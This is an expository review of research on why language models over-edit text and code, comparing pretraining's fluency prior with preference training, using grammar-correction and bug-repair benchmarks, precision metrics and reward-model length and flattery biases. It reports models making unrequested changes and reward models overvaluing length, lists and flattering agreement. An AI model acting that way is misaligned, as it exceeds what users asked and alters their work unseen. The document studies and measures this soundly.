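# Does over-editing by language models come from preference training or from pretraining?

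## What over-editing is and how it is measured

Over-editing, or overcorrection, means changing more of a text or program than the request called for. A student who asks a language model to fix the grammar of an essay may get back smoother sentences than she wrote, and a programmer who asks it to fix one bug may find the entire function rewritten. One explanation is that over-editing comes from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text and so comes to favour common wording over unusual wording. Another is that it comes from later training on human preferences, in which people rate answers higher when they look improved. Testing these explanations requires a definition of over-editing and a way to count it, neither of which is fully settled.

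*Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two ways of correcting text with a sentence by a learner of English: "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." A minimal edit repairs only what is clearly wrong, so it just changes "shorten" to "shortened". A fluency edit also makes acceptable text read more naturally, as in "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us." A model might go further and return something like "From this perspective, social media has greatly shortened the distance between us, allowing people to stay connected wherever they live." This version adds claims about how much the distance has shrunk and where people live, which the learner didn't make.

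A change is an over-edit when it doesn't match the request, so whether the fluent version is over-editing depends on what the learner asked for. Sakaguchi and colleagues thought it was the better correction and wanted the whole field to aim for fluency. They had experts and crowd workers correct the same test sentences under two instructions, one to make as few changes as possible and the other to make the text sound native. Under the fluency instruction, the crowd workers made about seven changes per sentence and the experts about four. Some of the crowd workers' changes added ideas, so people also add material when the instruction allows it. One learner had written that it is sometimes hard to find out whether one has a hereditary disease, and a crowd worker's version added that genetic factors can "simply be carried".

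Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey of the field, that minimal and fluent corrections are very hard to separate because every fluent correction contains the minimal ones. In *JFLEG*, a collection of fluency corrections, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) distinguish the two partly by size. A minimal edit changes one or two words to fix an immediate error, while a fluency edit reorders or rewrites a longer stretch. Replacing "scope" with "perspective" fits neither description well, because it changes only one word and no rule of grammar requires it.

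For finding the cause, it matters more whether an edit replaces acceptable wording or adds material. A learned tendency to favor common wording would readily explain why a model changes "scope" to "perspective", but less obviously why it adds a clause about staying connected. Preference training could explain the added clause, since a rater comparing two answers might well reward the fuller one. But pretraining could also explain additions. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the edits of three models by type and found false insertion rates above 50% for adjectives and adverbs, against 6 to 11% for spelling corrections. They attribute this to pretraining on text full of modifiers, but that is a conjecture because they did not compare models from different stages of training.

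### The stages of training

A modern chatbot goes through several kinds of training, usually in the following order, though developers repeat and mix them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the network on an enormous body of books, web pages and code to give a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). A model with only this training is called a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then trains it on example requests paired with desired answers, such as an instruction to correct a faulty paragraph, paired with the corrected paragraph. In preference training, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer can use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as the raters would, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Other methods skip the reward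 model and learn from the pairs directly. The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable results, where the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This check doesn't depend on human preferences, but unless the developer adds a penalty for size, a ten-line rewrite that passes the tests gets the same reward as a one-character fix.

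A tuned model, meaning one that has had supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both, can follow an instruction to edit. A base model given the line "Correct the grammar of this sentence" and a faulty sentence instead continues the text as similar pages tend to continue, perhaps with a second exercise or a remark from the teacher. Researchers therefore prompt base models with several faulty sentences, each followed by its correction, and then a final faulty sentence, so that the most likely continuation is a correction. This complicates any comparison of base and tuned models, because the examples show how much to change as well as what the task is. If a base model edits lightly after four light corrections, it may simply be continuing the pattern, which a tuned model given only an instruction never saw.

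The label "base" can also mislead. Labib and colleagues list "Base GPT-4o" and "Base LLaMA 3.3" among their results, and describe their runs without fine-tuning as a test of what pretraining alone provides. But both GPT-4o and the LLaMA model they used, LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, had already been tuned. "Base" there means only that the models had no further training for grammar correction, so the results don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

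### Precision, recall and F0.5

Research on grammar correction measures over-editing mostly by its effect on precision. Human annotators first correct a set of texts, and their corrections serve as references. A scoring program then breaks the model's output into separate edits and compares them with the annotators' edits. An edit that matches is a true positive (TP), an edit the annotators did not make is a false positive (FP), and an annotators' edit that the model failed to make is a false negative (FN). Then:

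precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's edits that the annotators also made, and recall is the share of the annotators' edits that the model also made. F0.5 combines the two, giving more weight to precision. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) gives the usual reason for this weighting, which is that wrong suggestions harm learners more than missed errors do.

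Suppose a text contains ten errors and three imaginary models correct it.

| Model | Edits made | Edits matching the reference | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Over-editing | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Timid | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The over-editing model corrects as many errors as the careful one, but its extra changes halve its precision and nearly halve its F0.5. The timid model scores highest, even though it leaves half the errors uncorrected.

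Precision also depends heavily on the text, so figures from different test sets should not be compared directly. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested gemma-2-9b-it, a small tuned model from Google, on three English test sets. The model's precision was 29.4% on web pages with few errors, 58.4% on a standard set with more, and 72.5% on JFLEG, whose references include fluency edits. Recall was nearly the same on all three (63.9%, 64.4% and 65.0%). The same model can therefore look like a severe over-editor on one test set and a fairly restrained one on another. Text with few errors gives a model fewer chances to make a correct edit but just as many to make an unnecessary one. On JFLEG, a rewording that would count as an error elsewhere may match a reference. The test sets also differ in how many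 reference corrections they supply per sentence.

Goto and colleagues also use "over-correction" for stray remarks, such as an opening line announcing the corrected sentence. These remarks also lower the score, but they have little to do with a preference for smoother prose.

### Valid corrections that count as errors

An edit counted as a false positive may still be correct. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner who writes that people "can build a day habit to eat less salt". The annotator's reference has "a daily habit". A model that writes "an everyday habit" has also fixed the error acceptably, but the scorer marks it wrong. The same model over-edits later in the sentence by inserting "and thus" where nothing was missing, and the scorer penalizes both edits equally.

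*Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) models each faulty sentence as having a set of valid corrections, each of which human annotators choose with some probability. It defines the coverage of a reference set as the probability that a correction drawn this way is already in the set. Citing that work, Zhan and colleagues write that even short sentences have more than a thousand valid corrections on average, while most test sets have one or two references.

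One remedy is to re-evaluate edits that were counted as errors because they differed from the reference. Labib and colleagues took 1,730 such edits by a GPT-4o model fine-tuned for grammar correction and had two other language models compare each one with the reference. Human evaluators settled disagreements between the two. The judges preferred the GPT-4o model's version in 35.6% of cases, called the two versions equally valid in 38.2%, and preferred the reference in 26.2%. They therefore rated nearly three quarters of the supposed errors at least as good as the reference.

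That is strong evidence that precision understates the quality of corrections, but much weaker evidence about over-editing, because the judges chose between two corrections and did not say whether the original wording needed any change. A fluency edit to a phrase that was already acceptable could easily win such a comparison. The figure also doesn't apply to models without that fine-tuning, whose F0.5 scores were much lower.

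The system that Zhan and colleagues built to keep valid edits from being marked wrong can also count a rewording of already correct text as a true positive, because it accepts any edit that is grammatical, keeps or clarifies the meaning and makes the sentence more fluent. An early study, *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used the most lenient standard. It counted any grammatical output that preserved the meaning as correct, so almost no rewording could count against a model. GPT-3.5 met this standard on 92.4% of 500 English sentences.

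### A benchmark with a known repair

Programs avoid the problem of missing references because a researcher can break working code on purpose and then knows how to fix it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of tasks with solutions and automatic tests. They put one or two small bugs into each correct solution, for example by changing "<" to "<=", shifting an index by one or reversing a sort order. They kept a broken program only if it failed the original tests. The functions average about ten lines. Reversing the bugs requires changing a single token in half the cases and never more than two lines.

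They then asked models to fix the bug and compared the result with the known repair. Let C be the broken program, G the program with the bug undone, and M the model's version. The distance d between two programs is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer program; comments and formatting do not count. Excess edit distance is

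E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

A model that only undoes the bug has an excess distance of zero. If a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong, the known repair has a distance of 0.01. A model that corrects the token and adds 25 more has a distance of 26/125, or 0.208. Subtracting the repair's 0.01 leaves an excess of about 0.2. The leading models in the study averaged 0.195 when the prompt did not ask them to preserve the original code.

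The measure applies only to repairs that pass the tests, so leaving the bug alone does not improve a model's score. But it does not distinguish additions from replacements. A model that fixed the bug and replaced 20 other tokens one for one would also score 0.2. A second measure, added cognitive complexity, partly addresses this by tracking extra branches and nesting.

Zhu and colleagues checked the distance against human judgment. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had produced them. They picked which repair in each pair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. When there was a majority preference, the majority chose the repair with the smaller excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Added complexity matched the majority's choice less often, at 72.7%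 and 69.2%.

The benchmark has some weaknesses. The plain request ends "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" could lead a model to do more than fix the function. The known repair is also not always the smallest possible one. In the same authors' later training experiments, 8.5% of correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the known repair did.

### How much of it is real

Zhu and colleagues ran a blinded audit of 100 working repairs with high excess distance, because agreement about which of two repairs is more faithful does not establish that the larger one contains unnecessary edits. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 repairs, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and could not decide on 4. Unnecessary edits therefore appeared in 82.3% of the repairs the annotator could decide on (95% confidence interval 73.5 to 88.6%). As far as one annotator can establish,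 large scores on this benchmark mostly reflect real over-editing.

Smaller excess scores are less certain evidence of over-editing. GPT-5.5 labelled all 8,195 working repairs in a wider sample for signs of over-editing. It found no signs in 65% of repairs with an excess between 0 and 0.1, and none in 30% of those between 0.1 and 0.3.

The most instructive check for prose was accidental. Grammar datasets store text with spaces around punctuation, and Staruch and colleagues wanted to restore ordinary spacing. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a tuned model, sentences that human annotators had already corrected and told it to change only the spaces. In 6 to 8% of sentences, it also changed words or punctuation, most often by inserting something. They then examined by hand 284 of these altered sentences from each of three datasets.

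| Verdict on the model's extra change | BEA-dev | BEA-train | FCE-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: it fixed an actual error | 80.8% | 78.7% | 71.7% |
| Optional: the original was also correct | 2.8% | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| Erroneous: it left or created a mistake | 12.6% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Not assessable | 3.9% | 6.6% | 3.9% |

Most of the extra changes fixed errors that the annotators had missed, such as a doubled "and" or "party" instead of "parties". A scorer that used those annotations as references would have counted these fixes as false positives.

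But the instruction was to change only spaces, so every one of these changes was an over-edit, including the essential ones. An edit can improve the text even if the user didn't ask for it, and an explanation of over-editing has to account for these unrequested repairs as well as the needless changes. Precision can't distinguish the two because it measures disagreement with an annotator, who may have missed an error or chosen a different valid wording.

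Scores of either kind are most safely used to compare two models, or two versions of one model, on the same inputs with the same request. A gap in precision can still mislead, because when there are few reference corrections, a model that fixes errors in ways annotators seldom choose is marked down more than one that fixes them in the usual way. A total score also can't identify the cause of over-editing, so researchers have to vary the training and see which kinds of edit become more or less common.

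## The case that pretraining is the cause

Researchers who build grammar correctors often trace over-editing to pretraining. Liang, Yang and colleagues write in *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction* that large language models overcorrect because pretraining teaches them to maximize "the likelihood of the next token", whereas grammar correction calls for minimal edits. Staruch and colleagues give the same reason for these models' fluent output but add a second, "the flexibility they gain from instruction fine-tuning". That tuning comes after pretraining, so pretraining is only part of their explanation. Both papers mention the cause in passing to motivate a new training method for correctors, and neither tests it by comparing a base model with its tuned version.

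### Rewriting a text word by word

A language model usually edits a text by writing all of it out again, one token at a time, whereas a person correcting a printed page marks only the errors. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, given the request, the original text and what it has written so far. The next word of the original normally gets by far the highest probability, because corrected texts mostly repeat their originals. Other words that fit also get some probability, and pretraining has made common wording more probable than unusual wording, a tendency called the fluency prior. If the original wording is unusual enough, a more common alternative can become more probable, and the model writes that instead. The writer sees an edit, even though no step established that the original was wrong.

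McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, express the idea with Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input means maximizing P(output | input). Because the input stays the same, that is equivalent to maximizing

P(input | output) × P(output)

In correction, the input is what the writer wrote and the output is what they should have written. The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability that someone who meant to write the output would have written the input. It favours leaving the text alone, since people write most words as they intend to. The second factor, the prior, is how probable the output is regardless of the input, and it favours common wording. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that computes these factors separately, not that the model does so itself.

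*A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that computes the prior and the likelihood separately. The prior comes from a base model that never sees the input sentence. The likelihood comes from a short table of how often writers type the intended character (96.2% of the time), a different one with the same pronunciation (2.3%), and so on.

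In one of their examples, Xiaoming wants to go to 宿州 (Suzhou), a lesser-known city in Anhui Province. Its name differs from that of 苏州, a famous city in Jiangsu Province, only in the first character and its tone. The base model gave the famous city a probability of 0.0039 and the lesser-known one 0.000003, a ratio of 1,300 to one. If the two first characters count as having the same pronunciation, the table favours the original by only 0.962 to 0.023, or about 42 to one. The combined score therefore favours the famous city by about 31 to one, and the system changes 宿州 to 苏州. To reduce such errors, Zhou and colleagues gave the table more weight wherever the language model was uncertain about the next token.

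This is direct evidence that a base model's probabilities can produce over-edits. But the set-up exaggerates the effect, because a chatbot can copy a rare name from the original text in its prompt.

An earlier kind of corrector also had to be kept from making too many changes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Transformer Language Models in Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) describes a system in which a language model such as GPT-2 scored the original sentence and a set of variants. The system accepted a variant only if its score beat the original's by a margin, which the researchers tuned on sample data. However, they justified the margin by the limits of the automatically generated variants, which contained mistakes and could not cover every kind of error.

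Even a small chance of substitution adds up over a text. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of replacing an acceptable word at each position, independently of the others. A 30-word sentence would then stay unchanged with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the model would alter about 45% of such sentences. With a 0.2% chance per position, it would alter only about 6% of these sentences, but still about 45% of paragraphs containing ten of them.

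These rates are invented, and real substitutions are not independent. One change often forces others, because the following words have to fit it. Liang and colleagues showed this with LLaMA2-7B by repairing only the first token of each edit in faulty corrections. Letting the model regenerate the words that followed gave an F0.5 score 6.7 points higher on one test set and 5.2 points higher on another than leaving those words unchanged. Clustered substitutions affect fewer sentences than the calculation suggests, but change those sentences more.

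Over-editing is not only a matter of chance either. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so it makes a substitution only where the alternative is more probable than the original. To separate accidental edits from consistent ones, Goto and colleagues sampled eight corrections of each sentence from one model and kept only the edits that recurred. They assumed that necessary corrections vary less than rewordings.

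One experiment on web pages with few errors kept an edit only if it appeared in all eight of a model's samples. For gemma-2-9b-it, precision rose from 29.4% under greedy decoding to 40.8%, while recall fell from 63.9% to 52.1%. These figures imply that for every 100 corrections the annotators made, the number of model edits that matched none of them fell from about 153 to about 76. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from about 249 to about 54. Much of the over-editing therefore varies between samples, but a considerable part does not. An edit with a probability of one half would appear in all eight samples only once in 256 times, so the edits that remain are mostly ones the model gives a high probability. Both models had been tuned after pretraining, so the experiment can't show which stage of training made those edits so probable.

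### Likely and unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* tests the Bayesian argument on tasks that have only one right answer, where the probability of the answer as ordinary text should not matter. In one task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded sentences written in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Some of the answers were ordinary sentences from a news site. Others were word sequences that the researchers had made improbable by replacing some words with unlikely ones and then shuffling them. GPT-4 did much better on the ordinary sentences, in this task and in three others:

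| Task | Accuracy, ordinary sentences | Accuracy, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Article swapping is the closest of these tasks to editing, because the model has to move a few words and copy the rest. In one sentence, GPT-4 moved the articles correctly but also made an unrequested change, from "he takes more in" to "he takes in more". The table's figures for this task are harder to interpret because the input and the answer share most of their words, so when one is improbable, the other usually is too. Further tests suggested that the probability of the answer mattered more than the probability of the input.

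People might also lose their place in shuffled words, so a more telling test changed just one word. The researchers replaced one word in ordinary sentences with a similarly spelled one that was grammatical but unlikely, then encoded the sentences in rot-13. When decoding them, both models wrote the expected word more often than the actual one. GPT-4 changed "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility", and in a sentence about a plan to collaborate with "otters", it changed "otters" to "others". The effect also appears in counting. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which restates the argument, reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, which is less common in text.

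The prior matters most when the input leaves the answer uncertain. GPT-4 was much worse at rot-10, a rare cipher, and sometimes decoded a sentence as an unrelated famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The prior should matter much less when a model only has to repeat a plain sentence, although *Embers of Autoregression* cites an earlier finding that models asked to repeat a sentence with a typo often fixed it. Correcting or improving a text falls somewhere in between, because the model can read every word but has to infer which ones the writer would want to keep.

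These results leave a serious gap, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both tuned models, and later training could have strengthened the pull toward likely text, or even caused it. The results still support the case for pretraining, because the researchers predicted the effect from the next-token objective before testing for it, and then found it across very different tasks.

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different kind of later training removes this bias. They used OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. It did better than the earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.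 The researchers suggest that the bias could enter while the model writes its reasoning, or when it settles on one line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible. All these models are now several generations old. Newer ones may do such tasks almost perfectly, which would hide any effect of probability, as happened when o1 sorted words until the researchers made the lists harder.

### Overcorrection before chat models

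Researchers complained of overcorrection in sequence-to-sequence correctors, which read a faulty sentence and write out a corrected one, much as a translation system would. These systems learned from pairs of faulty and corrected sentences, with no human ratings of their answers, which suggests that over-editing does not require preference training.

In *Sequence-to-Action*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) blame the way these correctors generate every sentence from scratch. They report that failures were more common when the original was long or contained rare or unknown words, which fits the position-by-position account. In one Chinese example, a standard corrector dropped an opening phrase containing two unknown words and began the sentence with "we" instead.

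If regeneration is the problem, an explicit option to copy should help. Li and colleagues added a component that decides at each position whether to copy the original token, skip it or generate a new one. In English, for systems first trained on artificial errors, precision rose from 69.4% to 74.0%, while recall fell from 42.5% to 38.9%. But in their stronger Chinese comparison, precision fell from 44.4% to 42.3% and recall rose. On a measure of how accurately each system kept original characters, the new system scored 96.7 and the standard one 96.6. So the option to copy made little consistent difference, although Li and colleagues say it significantly reduced overcorrection.

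In *Dynamic Negative Example Construction for Grammatical Error Correction using Contrastive Learning*, from the same year, He, Zhuang and Li give a different explanation. They ran a corrector developed for learners' writing on web pages by native speakers, which contain fewer errors, and its precision was only 19.2%. After further training on a small set of corrected web pages, precision doubled to 38.6%, while recall fell from 19.4% to 17.8%. They attribute the overcorrection to differences in the frequency and types of errors between learners' and native speakers' writing. On this account, the system had learned from its correction data how often errors occur. They infer over-edits from low precision rather than counting them separately, but precision also falls when a system finds a real error and corrects it wrongly.

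In *Alirector*, Yang and Quan (2024) define overcorrection more strictly, as changing characters that contain no error. Citing Li and colleagues, they attribute it to generative models' tendency to "replace low-frequency words with more frequent ones". They fine-tuned Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese language model, on correction pairs and counted 462 overcorrections. But that count matches the paper's precision and recall only if it includes every edit absent from the reference, and those edits include valid alternatives and failed attempts to fix real errors.

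The breakdown by type doesn't fit their explanation well either. Only 91 of the 462 were substitutions, where a common word could have replaced a rare one. Another 203 were deletions, 129 were insertions and 39 changed the word order. The fluency prior might still explain many of the deletions, since a shorter sentence usually has a higher total probability, but it explains the insertions less easily.

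These older systems show that overcorrection, at least as these papers measure it, does not require preference training. They are weaker evidence that pretraining is the cause, because some had no general pretraining. One of Li and colleagues' English correctors learned only from correction pairs, and more than a third of its edits still did not match the references. Such a system also learns by predicting the next token, so it can learn to prefer common wording from the corrected sentences. The evidence therefore suggests that the cause is next-token prediction in general, which pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share.

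*Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) partly isolates the effect of later training by comparing Baichuan2 with its tuned chat version, using each as a plain language model without instructions. Baichuan2 wrongly changed 8.3% of correct sentences on one test set and 1.6% on another, while the chat version changed 2.7% and 1.2%. The chat version also fixed far fewer real errors, so tuning may simply have made it worse at judging which text is likely. The result shows that over-editing can occur without chat tuning, but it is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when a user asks it for a correction.

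### Correctors that change too little

The main objection to this view is that many correctors have the opposite fault. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, find that small language models fine-tuned on correction data tend to undercorrect, making reliable edits but missing many errors, while large models working from a prompt tend to overcorrect. They collected these results on one set of learners' essays:

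| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| EditScorer (small, fine-tuned) | 67.3% | 36.1% |
| GECToR-2024 (small, fine-tuned) | 64.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Chat-LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 19.1% | 34.1% |
| Chat-LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned for correction | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned for correction | 60.9% | 51.1% |

If pretraining made every model over-edit to the same degree, the small correctors should over-edit as much as the prompted models, since many of them also start from pretrained language models. GECToR may over-edit less partly because it labels each word of the original with an operation such as keep, delete or replace, so it never has to regenerate the words it leaves alone. That can't be the full explanation, because T5-11B writes out the entire sentence and its precision is still far above that of the prompted models.

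A defender of the pretraining view can reply that fine-tuning data overrides the prior. In Bayesian terms, correction pairs teach a model how often writers make mistakes, which is the likelihood. A model trained on data with few errors learns that most words are already what the writer intended, so it changes a word only when an alternative is much more probable. The two LLaMA rows fit this reply, since fine-tuning tripled the same model's precision and also raised its recall. Staruch and colleagues varied the share of training sentences that contained errors when fine-tuning gemma-2-9b-it. When every sentence contained an error, precision was 60.7% and recall was 58.8%. When they added enough correct sentences to lower that share to about 40%, precision rose to 71.4% and recall fell to 53.4%.

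Staruch and colleagues also note that researchers who train correctors from scratch commonly remove already correct sentences from the data, because those systems miss too many errors. Large language models seem to need the opposite. This contrast fits the idea that pretraining makes a model more likely to edit, but the large models had usually been instruction-tuned too, which could have had the same effect.

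The reply answers the objection but also weakens the pretraining view. If a modest amount of correction data can change how much a model edits, then pretraining supplies only a starting tendency, which later training can strengthen or suppress. Chat models go through a great deal of later training. Pretraining can explain why their edits favor more common wording, but not why that later training failed to teach them to leave acceptable wording alone.

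## The case that preference training is the cause

Preference training may do more than fail to remove over-editing. It may teach the habit, because raters reward changes they can see.

A rater comparing two corrected versions of a paragraph can quickly tell which one reads better, but has to check both against the original line by line to find out which one kept more of the writer's wording. A correction is therefore unlikely to lose points for replacing an odd but deliberate phrase, and it may well look worse if it leaves a clumsy sentence alone. Text that needs no correction is the hardest case, because returning it unchanged is the right response but looks as if the model did no work. Developers can also worry about this impression. *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper on training models to rewrite text, calls very small edits undesirable because they risk "diminishing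 the perceived effectiveness of the system". Raters may also prefer text simply because it sounds familiar, a tendency called typicality bias, in which case pretraining and preference training would both contribute to over-editing.

The argument requires only that raters slightly prefer heavier rewriting. If that preference points the same way in most comparisons, training can turn it into a strong tendency to over-edit.

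### From comparisons to a habit

The raters' choices usually reach the chatbot through a reward model. Let R(x, y) be the score that the reward model gives answer y to request x. Developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

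Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose raters see many pairs of corrections that fix the same errors, one light and one heavy, and choose the heavy one 60% of the time. The formula gives 60% when the heavy correction scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model is trained only on the raters' choices, not their reasons.

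Reinforcement learning then changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher. To keep it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. Training maximizes

average R(x, y) − λ × D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

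new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(R(x, y) / λ)

The score gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a heavy correction by 1.5 to the power of 1/λ. If the chatbot originally made light and heavy corrections equally often, a λ of 0.5 raises the odds to 2.25 to one, so the chatbot makes the heavy correction 69% of the time. A λ of 0.1 raises them to about 58 to one, or 98%. In that case, raters who were split 60 to 40 would have produced a model that almost always rewrites heavily. Real training stops short of this optimum, and real pairs differ in many other ways. The effect also requires a preference that is consistent across kinds of text. If heavy corrections won for advertising copy and lost for legal contracts, a good reward model could learn the difference, and so could the chatbot.

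### Small preferences for length and structure

Something similar has happened with the length of answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) took 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that had already been supervised fine-tuned and trained them further on three sets of preference data. Only the first, WebGPT, used choices by human raters. The second used upvotes on Stack Exchange as preferences, and the third, RLCD, used pairs of replies generated by a language model, one meant to be better than the other.

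| Preference data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, it had hardly risen, so longer answers accounted for nearly all of the gain in reward. Training more than doubled the length of the model's answers, even though the raters had preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance.

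The reward models had trouble learning from most of the pairs. They scored only a few with confidence, and for those they relied mostly on length, even when it led them to the wrong answer. If the same thing happens with corrections, language models would learn to preserve less of the original text. Preference pairs make it easy to learn how polished a revision looks but hard to learn whether it kept everything that mattered.

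Changing the preference data also changed the length of the model's answers, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange pairs so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before preference training. Language models standing in for human judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary preference training 57% of the time. Balancing was less effective on RLCD, where the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62 afterward.

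Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. Long answers often also contain lists, so they needed pairs that differed mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to tone it down again, so that both versions showed signs of machine rewriting. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, scored the pairs. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

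The models tested, which included reward models and three chatbots acting as judges, preferred the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Overall, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

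The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had such formatting. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, so the reward models strongly favored a feature that the data favored only slightly, and people did not share that strong preference when they saw the feature in isolation. A reward model could come to overvalue heavy editing in the same way, even if careful raters dislike it. That would only require training data in which the better corrections also tended to be larger.

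However, both studies tested answers to questions and conversational replies, not revisions of a user's text. An answer has no original that it should resemble. The studies show how preference training can exaggerate a visible feature, but not that edit size is such a feature.

### How people judge corrected sentences

*Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2023) collected human ratings of corrections to 100 sentences from BEA-2019, a test set with minimal corrections, and 100 from the fluency collection JFLEG. The study is still useful because it shows which corrections its raters preferred, though both models are long out of date. Three crowd workers rated five versions of each sentence from 0 to 10: the uncorrected sentence, a human reference, the output of an earlier correction system, and the corrections by GPT-3.5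 and GPT-4. The instructions told them to focus on whether a correction kept the original meaning and sounded fluent and natural. The table gives their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with F0.5 out of 100.

| Version | Human rating, BEA-2019 | F0.5, BEA-2019 | Human rating, JFLEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.449 | 0 | 0.465 |
| Human reference | 0.706 | 84.0 | 0.712 |
| Earlier system | 0.568 | 39.1 | 0.662 |
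| GPT-3.5 | 0.769 | 37.9 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4 | 0.788 | 38.0 | 0.809 |

The raters put both GPT models above the human references on both sets. But the models' F0.5 scores on the minimal-edit sentences were slightly below the earlier system's. The gap was much wider on the full BEA-2019 test set, where GPT-4 scored 52.8 and the best earlier system 72.9.

Some of the highest ratings went to corrections that added material. One learner wrote that driving is convenient because you can carry more things in your own car "than travelling by car". GPT-4 changed the ending to "when traveling by public transportation", which the learner had not mentioned, and the raters gave it 9 out of 10. The human reference correction, which kept the mention of a car, got 4. Another sentence was missing its verb: "If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately." GPT-3.5 added "will be cancelled" and got 9.66,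 while GPT-4 added "will be shown" and got 4. Both additions were guesses, and the raters rewarded only the plausible one, although they could not know what the writer meant.

Coyne and colleagues acknowledge that their raters tended to prefer extensive rewrites. But these rewrites often fixed more errors. In a sentence about a trip to Agra, the human reference left the clumsy "and the place I visited was Agra" and scored 3.66, while GPT-4 wrote "This reminds me of a recent trip I took to Agra" and scored 10. A rater could prefer GPT-4's version without caring how many words it changed. The averages also obscure variation between sentences. Both GPT models beat the reference by more than two points on 14 of the BEA-2019 sentences, but the reference beat both by that much on 13.

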